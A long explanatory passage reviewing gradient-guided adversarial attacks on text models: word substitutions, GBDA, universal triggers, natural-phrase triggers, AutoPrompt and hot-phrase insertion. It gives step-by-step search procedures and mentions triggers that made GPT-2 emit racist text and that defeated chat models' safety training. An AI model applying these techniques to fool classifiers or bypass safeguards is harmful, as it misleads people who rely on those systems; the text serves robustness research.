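The list contains synonyms, typos that happen to be real words (such as "god" for "good"), and keywords that depend on the film's genre. Samanta and Mehta give the example of the keyword "hilarious", which is praise for a comedy but criticism of a horror film. A classifier that ignores the genre learns that "hilarious" is positive, so adding it to a negative review of a horror film can mislead the classifier but not a reader who knows the genre. A keyword can replace a word only if both are the same part of speech.

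On IMDB reviews, the attack reduced accuracy from 74.53% to 32.55% with genre keywords and to 57.31% without them, so much of the drop came from these keywords. The attack changed the classification of 90.64% of the reviews when it used the keywords and 42.76% when it didn't. Accuracy probably didn't fall further because the attack starts from the model's prediction rather than the true label, and so turned some wrong answers into right ones.

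Samanta and Mehta report an average similarity of 0.92 between the original and altered reviews, measured with a standard language-processing tool, but their printed examples are less convincing. In one, the vampire film went from "a real winner" to "a real whiner", and "an interesting 2 hours" became "an 2 hours". "Whiner" probably got onto the list as a typo because it is spelled much like "winner", but it is a real word and turns praise into criticism.

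### HotFlip with strict constraints

Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to words by computing the gradient for one-hot word vectors. The score of a flip is the same as for characters, but they allowed a flip only under these conditions:

- The cosine similarity of the two words' embeddings is above 0.8. This measure compares the directions of two vectors, and is 1 if they are the same.
- Both words are the same part of speech.
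- The original word isn't a stop-word, meaning a very common word such as "the" or "of", since replacing these usually makes a sentence ungrammatical.
- The new word isn't another form of the same word.

"HotFlip: White-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classification" tested word replacement on a convolutional sentiment classifier, using the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. Replacing one or two words produced only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. The paper concluded that such examples are too rare to be much of a threat to a word-level model.

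Some of the 41 examples help explain how the classifier works. A reviewer called "Enigma" a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", and changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier label the sentence incorrectly. The sentence is at least as negative as before because the praise is sarcastic, but the classifier apparently gave the stronger positive word more weight than the context. The constraints also allowed a poor replacement, "infuses" for "exudes", in a sentence about an actor who "exudes none of the charm" that viewers might expect.

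The 2% depends on the constraints as much as on the classifier, because a lower similarity threshold would have allowed more flips and more changes of meaning. Strict constraints also make the gradient less useful, because its main advantage is scoring a whole vocabulary at once. If only a few replacements are permitted, the attacker can run the model on all of them. Berger and colleagues' tests had an average of 0.72 options per word, so a 20-word sentence would have about 14 permitted replacements, each needing one run.

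### Word attacks on transformers

Attacks on transformers usually replace subword tokens, which may be only part of a word. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, developed GBDA, an attack that searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. It works as follows:

1. At each position, give every token in the vocabulary a weight, with by far the largest weight on the token already there.
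2. Use these weights and some random noise to form a mixture of tokens at each position, and run the model on the mixed embeddings. This is the Gumbel-softmax trick that CWBA also uses.
3. Compute a loss from the model's margin, add penalties for text that is unlikely or differs in meaning from the original, and adjust the weights along the gradient. Repeat this 100 times with ten mixtures each.
4. Draw up to 100 real texts from the final distribution until one of them fools the model.

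The first penalty comes from a language model and is high when a token is improbable given the tokens before it. The second compares each token of the original with the altered text, using vectors that take context into account. Both penalties are differentiable, so the search can use gradients to balance them against the attack, whereas HotFlip's constraints exclude words outright.

For BERT, with a vocabulary of about 30,500 tokens, a text of 50 tokens has more than 1.5 million weights. The attack took about 20 seconds per text, and it reduced the accuracy of three transformers to below 10% on news and reviews:

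| Texts | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.1% → 7.6% | 99.2% → 7.1% |
| AG's News | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% | 95.1% → 2.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% | 97.3% → 4.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% | 93.0% → 3.0% |

Mixtures worked much better in GBDA than in the gradient version of Charmer. GBDA draws many texts from its distribution and tests them, whereas Charmer's gradient version takes only the sentence with the largest weight. GBDA can also change any number of tokens at once.

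The distribution is also useful against a model whose gradients the attacker cannot access. Guo and colleagues optimised it on GPT-2 and then tried texts drawn from it on BERT, using only the label BERT returned. This reduced BERT's accuracy on AG's News to 8.8%, with an average of 107 queries. BERT-Attack, an established method that does not use gradients, reduced it to 10.6% with 213 queries and also needed BERT's class probabilities.

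The penalty for unlikely text clearly improves the results. Without it, an attack on a report about Turkey's talks with the European Union produced strings such as "accessrage negotiations". Adding the penalty made the sentences grammatical, but the altered report described talks with Barcelona instead of the European Union.

In another example, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. GBDA changed "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration" to "There is varying assigned value", and the model's answer went from contradiction to entailment. A careful reader might also change the answer, because the original sentence denies that a limit exists and the new one implies that there are several. Guo and colleagues, however, present this as a minimal change that keeps most of the meaning.

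GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, and it does not directly limit how many it replaces. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) adds such a limit to an attack based on gradient projection, so that only a few words of a sentence change. This attack had a higher success rate than GBDA on every dataset except one for natural language inference, where the two were comparable.

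Success rates like these are weak evidence about robustness if the replacements change the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge individual replacements from four word-substitution attacks on BERT, and estimated from these judgements that 96% to 99% of the attacks didn't preserve meaning. A processing step after training, combined with training on similar alterations, reduced the success rates to below 5%. They concluded that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests. Gradient-based attacks can have the same problem with meaning, because a replacement's effect on meaning doesn't depend on whether the attacker found it with a gradient or by querying the model.

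An attack can use the gradient only to choose which word to replace, and take the replacement from a thesaurus. In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) used this method on a BERT model that classifies tweets as positive, negative or neutral. They ranked the words by averaging the gradients of each word's tokens, looked up synonyms with the same part of speech, and rejected any altered tweet whose similarity to the original was below 0.9. They then ran the model on each remaining candidate.

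The attack succeeded on 64.86% of the tweets that the model had classified as negative, with two replacements on average. The model's overall accuracy fell only from 80.33% to 70.29%, partly because the attack targeted only negative tweets and partly because Subedi and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the model's confidence in the negative class fell below 0.5. With three classes, this can happen without the label changing.

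Their counts imply that the model classified about 7,780 tweets as negative. This is more than a quarter of the 27,481 tweets in the dataset, so the test probably included many tweets they had trained the model on, as in Papernot and colleagues' experiment. They also didn't compare their ranking with a random one, so the results don't show how much the gradient helped.

A thesaurus doesn't guarantee natural text either. The attack changed "stupid bipolar weather ruined my day off" to "rediculous manic weather obliterated my day off", which is readable but odd. It also changed "pretty bad quality" to "awesomely iffy quality", which introduces a positive word, "awesomely".

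A masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it, can suggest replacements that suit the sentence. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares such replacements with the gradient-guided ones chosen by HotFlip and GCG, in attacks on systems that rank search results, models that score answers, and generative language models. The gradient-guided replacements tended to produce nonsense, while those from the masked language model were much more readable and could still make the attacks succeed.

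## Word sequences that work on any input

An attacker who replaces words has to start a new search for every text and find substitutes that keep its meaning. With the universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues, the attacker searches only once and leaves the original texts unchanged. Using a finished trigger requires no access to the model, so the attacker can share it with people who know nothing about gradients.

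### How the search works

The attacker chooses a target output and looks for the trigger with the lowest average loss for that output over a collection of texts. To make a sentiment classifier label positive reviews as negative, the search runs as follows:

1. Choose the length of the trigger and start with a neutral filler, such as "the the the". Longer triggers work better, and shorter ones are easier to hide.
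2. Put the trigger in front of every review in a batch of positive reviews.
3. Compute the loss for "negative" on each review, find its gradient at each trigger position, and average these gradients over the batch.
4. For one trigger position, use the average gradient to shortlist replacement words.
5. Run the model on the batch with each candidate and keep the trigger with the lowest measured loss, or the best few in a beam search.
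6. Continue with the other positions and with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, "the the the" turned into "zoning tapping fiennes".

Averaging is possible because the added words give all the texts something in common. The third word of one review may be "film" and that of another "never", so no single flip applies to both. In the trigger, every text has the same word at the same position. If a is the present trigger word, b a candidate, and hᵢ the gradient for text i, the average estimated change in loss over n texts is

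[(e_b − e_a) · h₁ + … + (e_b − e_a) · hₙ] / n = (e_b − e_a) · (average of the hᵢ)

The attacker therefore needs to score the vocabulary only once per position, however many texts are in the batch.

Averaging also changes which word wins. Suppose that replacing "the" with A or B would reduce the loss for "negative" by these made-up amounts:

| Replacement | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Average |
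| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An attacker targeting only the first review would choose A, while the universal attack chooses B. Effects that depend on the wording of one review tend to cancel out across reviews, so the search favours words that push the model the same way in many contexts.

A trigger could still work better on the texts used to find it than on others, so Wallace and colleagues searched on one part of each dataset and tested on another. This risk seems small. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) repeated the attack in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, and a three-word trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 20.3% for the texts used in the search and 18.9% for new ones.

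### Does the correct answer stay the same?

Adding three odd words to the start of a review leaves the reviewer's own text intact, so the correct label shouldn't change and the attacker doesn't need synonyms. This reasoning fails if the trigger itself expresses an opinion. Adding "amazing" to a negative review would make it mixed, so Wallace and colleagues excluded words on a published sentiment list from their sentiment triggers.

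*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that without such a ban, the same search returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. A classifier is correct to treat these words as criticism. The list of barred words also misses some words that express sentiment. When Song and colleagues repeated the work with the same list, the trigger for negative reviews was "vividly riveting soar", and most readers would take "riveting" as praise.

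Similar doubts apply to natural language inference, in which the model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues add a single word before the hypothesis, and the most effective words include "nobody" and "never". A statement that a man is sleeping could be read as a clumsy denial if "never" comes before it. They didn't ask people to label the altered pairs, so some of the model's new answers may be defensible.

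### Results on classifiers

The sentiment classifier, trained on SST, was a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the front of reviews reduced its accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Accuracy on positive reviews fell further with longer sequences, from 46% with one word to 13% with ten.

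Wallace and colleagues also attacked a classifier that used ELMo, a recurrent language model that computes a word's embedding from its characters and its context. A word's embedding changes with the sentence, so there is no fixed table of word embeddings to multiply by the gradient. But the embeddings of single characters are fixed, and the attacker can search over those. One made-up word of four characters, "u^{b", reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. Another, "m&s~", reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%.

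For inference they used SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. They averaged the gradients of two models, ESIM and a decomposable attention model (DA), and kept a version of DA with ELMo embeddings out of the search to test whether the triggers would transfer. The table gives accuracy with the most damaging word for each class, averaged over the models:

| Correct answer | Word added | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
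| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

The trigger "nobody" made DA label 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. The trigger for contradictions did the most damage to the model that was not used in the search.

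Contradictions were much harder to attack, and nearly all the errors were in one direction. DA labelled 5.1% of the contradictions as entailment without a trigger, and a smaller share with any of the five best trigger words. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the hypothesis shares many words with the premise. A fixed trigger can't share words with every premise, so it would not be able to exploit such a tendency.

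### Reading comprehension and transfer

SQuAD is a set of questions about short paragraphs, where the answer is always a stretch of words from the paragraph. The attacker can therefore put a wrong answer into the trigger and search for surrounding words that make the model select that answer. Wallace and colleagues fixed one answer for each type of question, such as "january 2014" for "when" questions and "new york" for "where" questions, and put the ten-word trigger in front of the paragraph. They counted an attack as successful only if the model returned exactly the planted answer.

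They searched for triggers on BiDAF, a recurrent model, and then tested them on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two versions of BiDAF, one that uses ELMo and one that reads characters.

| Question | BiDAF, planted answer alone | BiDAF, full trigger | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why | 0.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
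| Who | 13.8% | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

The words around the planted answer clearly matter on BiDAF, but on the other models, part of the apparent transfer comes from the answer itself. For "when" questions on QANet, the date alone succeeded 19.2% of the time, and the rest of the trigger added only 1.6 percentage points.

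The words around the answer in a trigger hardly depend on the answer they were optimised for. When Wallace and colleagues put a different answer into each finished trigger, for example "los angeles" instead of "new york", the success rates on BiDAF were between 40.8% and 49.2%.

Searching for triggers on two BiDAF models that differed only in their random starting point improved transfer to other models. For "why" questions, the search returned the same trigger as the search on one model, but for the other three question types, seven of the nine transfer rates rose. For instance, the "where" trigger's transfer rate to the ELMo version rose from 5.9% to 30.7%.

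Removing any word from a trigger made it worse on BiDAF, but some shortened triggers did much better on the ELMo version, where the one for "why" questions reached 72.9%. This is probably the source of the 72% in the paper's abstract, and it is more than double the rate on the model used for the search. The researchers found the best deletions by querying the ELMo version, so the 72.9% isn't a result of transfer alone.

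### Text generation

Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, an early transformer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Generated text has no single correct label, and a fluent model will continue whatever the user has written, so they aimed for a type of content instead of a fixed sentence. Their trigger of six subword tokens made the smallest version of GPT-2 produce racist text. They labelled the samples themselves, which they acknowledge is subjective, and judged 63 of 100 to be explicitly racist, compared with 2% when the prompt was only one word from the trigger. The rate was 58% on a version with about three times as many parameters.

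GPT-2's tokenizer can split a finished trigger into different tokens from the ones the search chose, a problem that also affected CWBA. Wallace and colleagues therefore converted the trigger back into text and tokenized it again after every replacement. With triggers of three to six tokens, this rarely caused problems.

Researchers have since used the same ranking step to defeat the safety training of chat models. However, a study cited in *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) found that such attacks transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models.

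### Why triggers work

A word can only work on nearly every input if the model has learned to associate it with an output regardless of context. Wallace and colleagues tested for such associations in the training data with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a class is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the class's share of examples containing the word divided by its share of all examples. If a third of all pairs are contradictions, but 90% of the pairs with a certain word in the hypothesis are, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. A word unrelated to the class has a PMI of 0.

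They ranked all the words in SNLI hypotheses by PMI and checked where ten trigger words for each target class fell in the ranking. All ten contradiction words were above the 97th percentile, with "nobody" ranked first. Eight of the neutral words were above the 95th percentile, but only five of the entailment words were. This order fits the attack results, since triggers aimed at entailment hardly worked.

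They also took words from the top of the PMI list without using gradients. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" to the hypothesis reduced DA's accuracy on entailment examples to between 1.5% and 3.8%. Other experiments confirm that attacks on SNLI require little searching. Song and colleagues tried 256 random three-word sequences, and the most damaging one reduced accuracy on entailment from 89.8% to 0.4%. Arockiaraj and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.6% with "sisters", the most damaging word in a random sample. The near-total failure on SNLI is therefore good evidence that the dataset is flawed, but it does little to show that an attacker needs gradients.

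The results differ on SQuAD, where Wallace and colleagues measured which words occur unusually often within four tokens of the answer to each type of question. Some trigger words do, such as "because", which has the highest PMI of all words that come before the answer to a "why" question. But the trigger for "who" questions contains "how", which never occurs in the four tokens before such an answer. Wallace and colleagues also built 20 triggers per question type at random from the ten highest-ranked words. The best of these succeeded on BiDAF for 25.5% of "who" questions, 29.1% of "when" questions, 19.9% of "where" questions and no "why" questions. Most of these rates are only slightly above those for the planted answer alone.

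Word order matters as well, which it wouldn't if the attack relied only on simple associations between single words and answers. Shuffling the words surrounding the planted answer reduced the average success rate for "why" questions from 31.6% to 1.7%, but for "where" questions only from 42.9% to 34.8%.

Wallace and colleagues also applied the triggers to questions cut down to their question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". BiDAF then selected the planted answer for 100% of the "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96.0% of the "why" questions. Given only the question word, the model selects whatever looks most like an answer of the right type, and the trigger places a date or a name in the most typical surroundings. Success rates on full questions are below 50%, so the rest of the question gives the model some protection.

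### Triggers that read like ordinary phrases

Most readers would notice the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", and a simple program could detect it from word frequency. Song and colleagues report that its words have an average frequency of 14 in SST, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. A defender could also run a grammar checker or measure the loss of a language model such as GPT-2 on the text, since nonsense is hard to predict.

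To find out whether such filters would be enough, Song and colleagues developed an attack called NUTS that produces more natural triggers. It relies on a text generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase and has learned from a large collection of ordinary sentences. The attacker adjusts the random numbers instead of the words:

1. Draw a list of random numbers, let the generator turn it into a phrase, and put the phrase in front of a batch of texts.
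2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the random numbers, using a version of the Gumbel-softmax trick to get past the choice of words.
3. Take a step along the gradient. If the list is now more than a set distance from where it started, move it back to that distance.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times from each of 256 starting points.
5. Choose the phrase with the lowest sum of the classifier's accuracy and 0.05 times GPT-2's average loss per token.

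This makes the small, continuous steps used in image attacks possible again, because the generator can turn any list of numbers into words. The limit in step 3 keeps the list in the region where the generator produces well-written text.

Song and colleagues compared NUTS with Wallace and colleagues' method, and tested each against a version without gradients that simply keeps the best of 256 random candidates. The table shows the accuracy of a recurrent sentiment classifier under attack:

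| Trigger | Positive reviews, 3 words | Positive reviews, 8 words | Negative reviews, 3 words | Negative reviews, 8 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.0% | 89.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Random words, best of 256 | 49.2% | 41.6% | 32.8% | 20.1% |
| Wallace and colleagues' search | 18.9% | 15.5% | 9.1% | 2.9% |
| Random natural phrases, best of 256 | 54.5% | 43.2% | 66.8% | 39.7% |
| NUTS | 43.0% | 27.0% | 20.0% | 8.6% |

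The gradient makes a real difference here, unlike on SNLI. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Wallace and colleagues' search also runs the model on its candidates and may have tested more than 256 of them, but this control is still fairer than a single random replacement. The gradient helps less when the attacker may use sentiment words. In Arockiaraj and colleagues' experiment without the ban on these words, the best random trigger, "pointless sooooo lifeless", reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 11.3%, while the gradient search reduced it to 8.6%.

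Natural phrasing reduces the attack's effect, especially in short triggers. The best three-word phrase for negative reviews was "combined energy efficiency", which has nothing to do with films. Longer phrases, such as "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", sounded less natural.

### Detecting triggers by their wording

People found the NUTS triggers more natural than Wallace and colleagues' triggers, but still often noticed them. Song and colleagues showed crowd workers texts with and without triggers and asked whether each was natural. The workers called 72.0% of the texts with Wallace and colleagues' triggers unnatural, 50.5% of those with NUTS triggers, and 14.4% of the untouched texts. A moderator who rejected every text that looked unnatural would therefore catch about half of the NUTS texts, but would also reject about one in seven genuine texts.

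Automatic filters have more trouble. One grammar checker found errors in 28.1% of the words in the older sentiment triggers and 21.9% in the natural ones, a small difference. Language model loss separates the two kinds better on film reviews. On SNLI, however, the NUTS triggers had a lower average GPT-2 loss than the original sentences, so a filter for high loss wouldn't single them out.

A filter that averages the loss over the whole text could miss even a nonsensical trigger. Suppose the 20 words of a review have an average loss of 5 and three trigger words average 12. The overall average rises only to 5.9, which may be within the normal range for reviews. Scoring every few words separately would expose the trigger, but it would also flag unusual names and quotations in genuine texts.

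Song and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't have to accept a weaker attack to use more natural phrases. Among the 256 candidate phrases for negative reviews, a phrase's GPT-2 loss had almost no correlation with the model's accuracy when the phrase was added (−0.08). Choosing the final phrase by accuracy alone would have reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 7.7% instead of 8.6%, while raising the GPT-2 loss from 6.65 to 8.88. But all of these candidates came from the same generator, and the difference between NUTS and the unrestricted search shows that limiting the attacker to such phrases weakens the attack.

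Arockiaraj and colleagues try a simpler method for finding readable triggers. They keep Wallace and colleagues' ranking, allow only sequences with common grammatical patterns such as adverb-adjective-noun, and subtract a penalty for text to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. One of the resulting triggers is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and the best trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 4%. This phrase would pass a grammar check, but it is also plainly a negative opinion, so the experiment doesn't show that a trigger can be readable, effective and irrelevant to the correct answer at the same time. The experiment also builds on code and data from 2019, so despite its date it provides little evidence about current models.

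### The same search for useful prompts

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the ranking step to help a model instead of misleading it. BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers, learn by predicting missing words. To classify a review without further training, one can add a phrase with a gap, such as "this movie was ...", and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "fantastic" or "terrible". The result depends heavily on the phrase, and writing a good one takes guesswork.

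AutoPrompt adds trigger tokens between the review and the gap and searches for the tokens that make the correct answer most probable. Shin and colleagues leave out the term for the present token, which doesn't affect the ranking within a position, and test the highest-ranked candidates on a separate batch of reviews. Accuracy on SST sentences was:

| Model | Hand-written prompt | AutoPrompt | Trained on the task |
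| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| RoBERTa | 85.2% | 91.4% | 96.7% |

The best prompt for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Nobody would have written it by hand, which suggests that a sequence can steer a transformer towards a right or wrong answer without making sense to people.

However, the comparison with hand-written prompts overstates how much the trigger tokens contributed. The hand-written prompts used one answer word per class, while AutoPrompt could add up the probabilities of several automatically chosen words. In an appendix, Shin and colleagues report that using three answer words instead of one raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while changing the number of trigger tokens had little effect. For RoBERTa, the answer words alone could explain AutoPrompt's whole advantage over the hand-written prompts.

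Shin and colleagues also searched for prompts that draw facts out of BERT, such as which instrument a musician plays. BERT's first answer was right 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt, 31.1% with hand-written prompts and 34.1% with the best single prompts from an earlier automatic method. To keep answers out of the prompts, they barred the search from using proper nouns or any answer in the training data. They acknowledge that their method needs labelled examples, its prompts are hard to interpret, and the search is sometimes brittle.

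Later work on automatic prompts mostly stopped using gradients. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with Prompt Distillation* (2025) attributes this to the computation gradients require and the unreadable tokens they produce, and describes methods in which a language model writes and revises the prompt. *PromptAttack* (2022) turned AutoPrompt back into an attack by choosing prompt tokens that make a classifier's predictions worse.

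### Triggers on later models

There is less evidence on transformers than on recurrent models, but it is consistent with the recurrent results. Song and colleagues took triggers found on their recurrent classifier and tested them on a BERT classifier that, without them, was over 91% accurate on both positive and negative reviews. The triggers lowered its accuracy by 13.9 percentage points on positive reviews and 51.2 on negative ones.

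A trigger can also carry over from a general language model to classifiers built on it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, searched for triggers that made RoBERTa worse at predicting missing words in Wikipedia text, without using any classification task. They then trained prompt-based classifiers on a few examples each for six tasks, including fake news detection and sentiment analysis, and let the attacker try three triggers on each text. Triggers of five tokens succeeded on 49.9% of the texts on average, compared with about 18% for five random words with the same number of tries. Triggers found on RoBERTa succeeded about 41% of the time on classifiers built from BERT. The results varied with the wording of the prompt, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points.

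Many of these triggers look like leftover text from web pages, for example "Email Cancel Send". Xu and colleagues think such fragments got into the training data through badly cleaned pages, and the model learned false associations with them. This resembles the explanation for SNLI, except that the flaw is in the general training text, so it affects every task. Classifiers trained in the conventional way, with a new output layer instead of a prompt, weren't vulnerable to the triggers. Since the triggers consist of words that look out of place, Xu and colleagues propose filtering out such words as a defence.

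Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, also study language models used as classifiers. They observe that earlier work usually optimised triggers for one task or model, which makes results hard to compare and limits transfer.

In the newest test, Liu, Wang and Xiao attacked Jev, a commercial model with undisclosed parameters. Jev answers a developer's question about a document by giving a probability for each permitted answer. They had no gradients, so they used only these probabilities to search for suffixes. One short suffix per dataset changed the answer on 43% of documents not used in the search, with rates from 10% to 67% depending on the dataset. A neutral note of the same kind changed none. They barred words that name the subject of the question so that the correct answer would stay the same. One suffix found with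 a question about computer science papers also changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets, with questions about topics such as sports news and patents.

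## Finding and altering influential phrases

In a 2017 attack, Liang and colleagues used the gradient to find the phrases that most influence a classifier, then wrote changes to each text by hand so that they fit the sentence. By contrast, the words of a universal trigger rarely suit the text around them, because the trigger has to work on any input.

### From hot characters to hot phrases

Their main target was the character model of Zhang and colleagues, with 560,000 training descriptions in 14 classes such as Company, Building and Film. The attacker begins with these training texts:

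1. For each text, compute the gradient of the loss for every entry of every character's one-hot vector.
2. Mark the 50 characters with the largest gradients, regardless of sign. These are the hot characters.
3. Call a word hot if it contains at least three hot characters.
4. Join neighbouring hot words into a hot phrase. A hot word without hot neighbours is a phrase by itself.
5. Count the hot phrases in all the texts of each class.

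Suppose "a historic stone church" has five hot characters in "historic", two in "stone" and four in "church". Then "historic" and "church" are separate hot phrases. With one more hot character in "stone", all three words would form a single hot phrase.

Liang and colleagues call the most frequent phrases of a class its hot training phrases. For the class Building, the most frequent was "historic", with 7,279 occurrences, followed by "building", "church", "Register" and "located". An attacker who wants the model to predict Building inserts phrases from this list. To decide where to make changes, the attacker applies steps 1 to 4 to the text under attack and finds that text's hot sample phrases.

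Step 2 takes 50 characters from every text, so a text that the model classifies with near certainty counts as much as any other, even though its gradients are tiny.

The list for Building also contains "is a" in eighth place and "is" in tenth. Neither fits the published rule, since "is" has only two letters and a hot word needs three hot characters. Liang and colleagues may have counted the spaces around a word, or followed a rule they didn't describe. The two entries also show that plain counting picks up phrases found in encyclopedia descriptions of almost anything. A measure such as PMI would have corrected for that.

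HotFlip uses the gradient for each possible token to choose a replacement. Here, the attacker uses only the gradient's size, which shows how sensitive the loss is to a phrase. It doesn't show whether the phrase counts for or against the class, or what to replace it with. In a set of product reviews, for example, "not" was the most common hot phrase for negative reviews and the seventh most common for positive ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that layer-wise relevance propagation could improve the search, because it traces a prediction back to individual words and separates those that support it from those that count against it.

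### Inserting a word or a fact

The simplest attack is to insert one hot training phrase next to a hot sample phrase. The model classified a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange as Company with 99.7% confidence. Liang and colleagues then inserted "historic" before the text's hot sample phrase, which began with "principal stock exchange of Uganda", and the model predicted Building with 88.6% confidence. The sentence still reads naturally, although "historic" doesn't suit an exchange that opened in 1998.

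Most attacks need several phrases, and a string of them would look out of place. Liang and colleagues borrowed a solution from natural language watermarking, in which an author hides a mark of ownership in a text by slightly changing its wording. They put several hot training phrases into one aside that the reader doesn't need.

The inserted aside can be true. The researchers took a description of an EP by the South Korean band Big Bang, searched the web for facts about the band's label, YG Entertainment, and added that it was "an entertainment company founded in 1996 in Seoul, South Korea". The addition contains three hot training phrases for the class Company ("entertainment", "company" and "founded"), and it changed the prediction from Album with 99.9% confidence to Company with 94.0%.

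When the researchers couldn't find a suitable fact, they invented one. They added the sentence "Lionceau has appeared in an American romantic movie directed by Cameron Crowe" to a description of a light aircraft, the APM 20 Lionceau. The prediction changed from Means of Transportation (99.9%) to Film (90.2%). They rejected inventions that someone could disprove online. That makes the attack harder to detect, but the altered text still makes a false claim about the aircraft.

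### Modifying and removing phrases

An attacker can also alter a hot sample phrase. In the character model, this means using a common misspelling, such as "flim" for "film", or a look-alike character, such as the digit 1 for the letter l.

Removal is riskier because hot sample phrases often carry the main information in a text. Liang and colleagues therefore removed only inessential words, such as some adjectives and adverbs. For example, in a description of the series *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, deleting "British" from the hot sample phrase "seven-part British television series" lowered the model's confidence in Film from 95.5% to 60.5%. The model still predicted Film, and Liang and colleagues found that removal alone was often too weak to change a prediction.

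Several changes together can succeed where each one alone fails. The model classified a text about three parkways in Boston as Building with 83.7% confidence. Liang and colleagues tried three changes, first separately and then together:

| Change | Fall in confidence in Building |
| --- | --- |
| Remove "historic" | 27.3 points |
| Add "Some exhibitions of Navy aircrafts were held here" | 17.5 points |
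| Replace a letter in "Castle" with a look-alike | 10.1 points |
| All three | at least 79.4 points |

With all three changes, the model predicted Means of Transportation with 95.7% confidence, leaving at most 4.3% for Building. The drops in Building's probability from each change alone add up to only 54.9 percentage points. Converting logits into probabilities explains part of the difference. If each change had reduced the odds of Building by the same factor as it did alone, Building would have ended at about 21%. Its actual probability was much lower, so the changes also reinforced one another.

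### The same attack on a word model

Liang and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network that takes words as input, with separate versions for film reviews, product reviews and opinions. Finding hot phrases is simpler here because the attacker can directly select the words whose embeddings have the largest gradients.

| Change | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insert "boring" into a film review, giving "last boring summer" | Positive, 97.8% | Negative, 90.2% |
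| Add to a product review that some people "might think the design is awesome and amazing" | Negative, 99.7% | Positive, 87.3% |
| Replace "different from" with "not" in a remark that a song's composer is different from the artist | Positive, 83.9% | Negative, 92.0% |
| Remove "promotion of world security" from a list of aims | Objective, 87.8% | Subjective, 69.3% |

The film review praises *Spider-Man* as better than the previous summer's blockbusters. Calling that summer boring doesn't make the review less favourable, so the model's new answer is clearly an error. The replacement of "different from" is also convincing because it hardly changes the meaning. The last example is weaker because it deletes one of the aims in the list, which is an important detail.

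### Targeted attacks and a test with readers

Liang and colleagues carried out 26 targeted attacks on the character model to find out whether they could reach any class they chose. In 13 of these, they moved one description of a means of transportation into each of the other 13 classes. For the rest, they took one text from each of those 13 classes and moved it into one other class.

They report that all 26 attacks succeeded. On average, each attack inserted 2.5 hot training phrases, modified 1.0 hot sample phrases and removed 0.6. Four attacks needed only one change. The model's average confidence was 98.1% in the original class before the attack and 84.7% in the target class afterwards.

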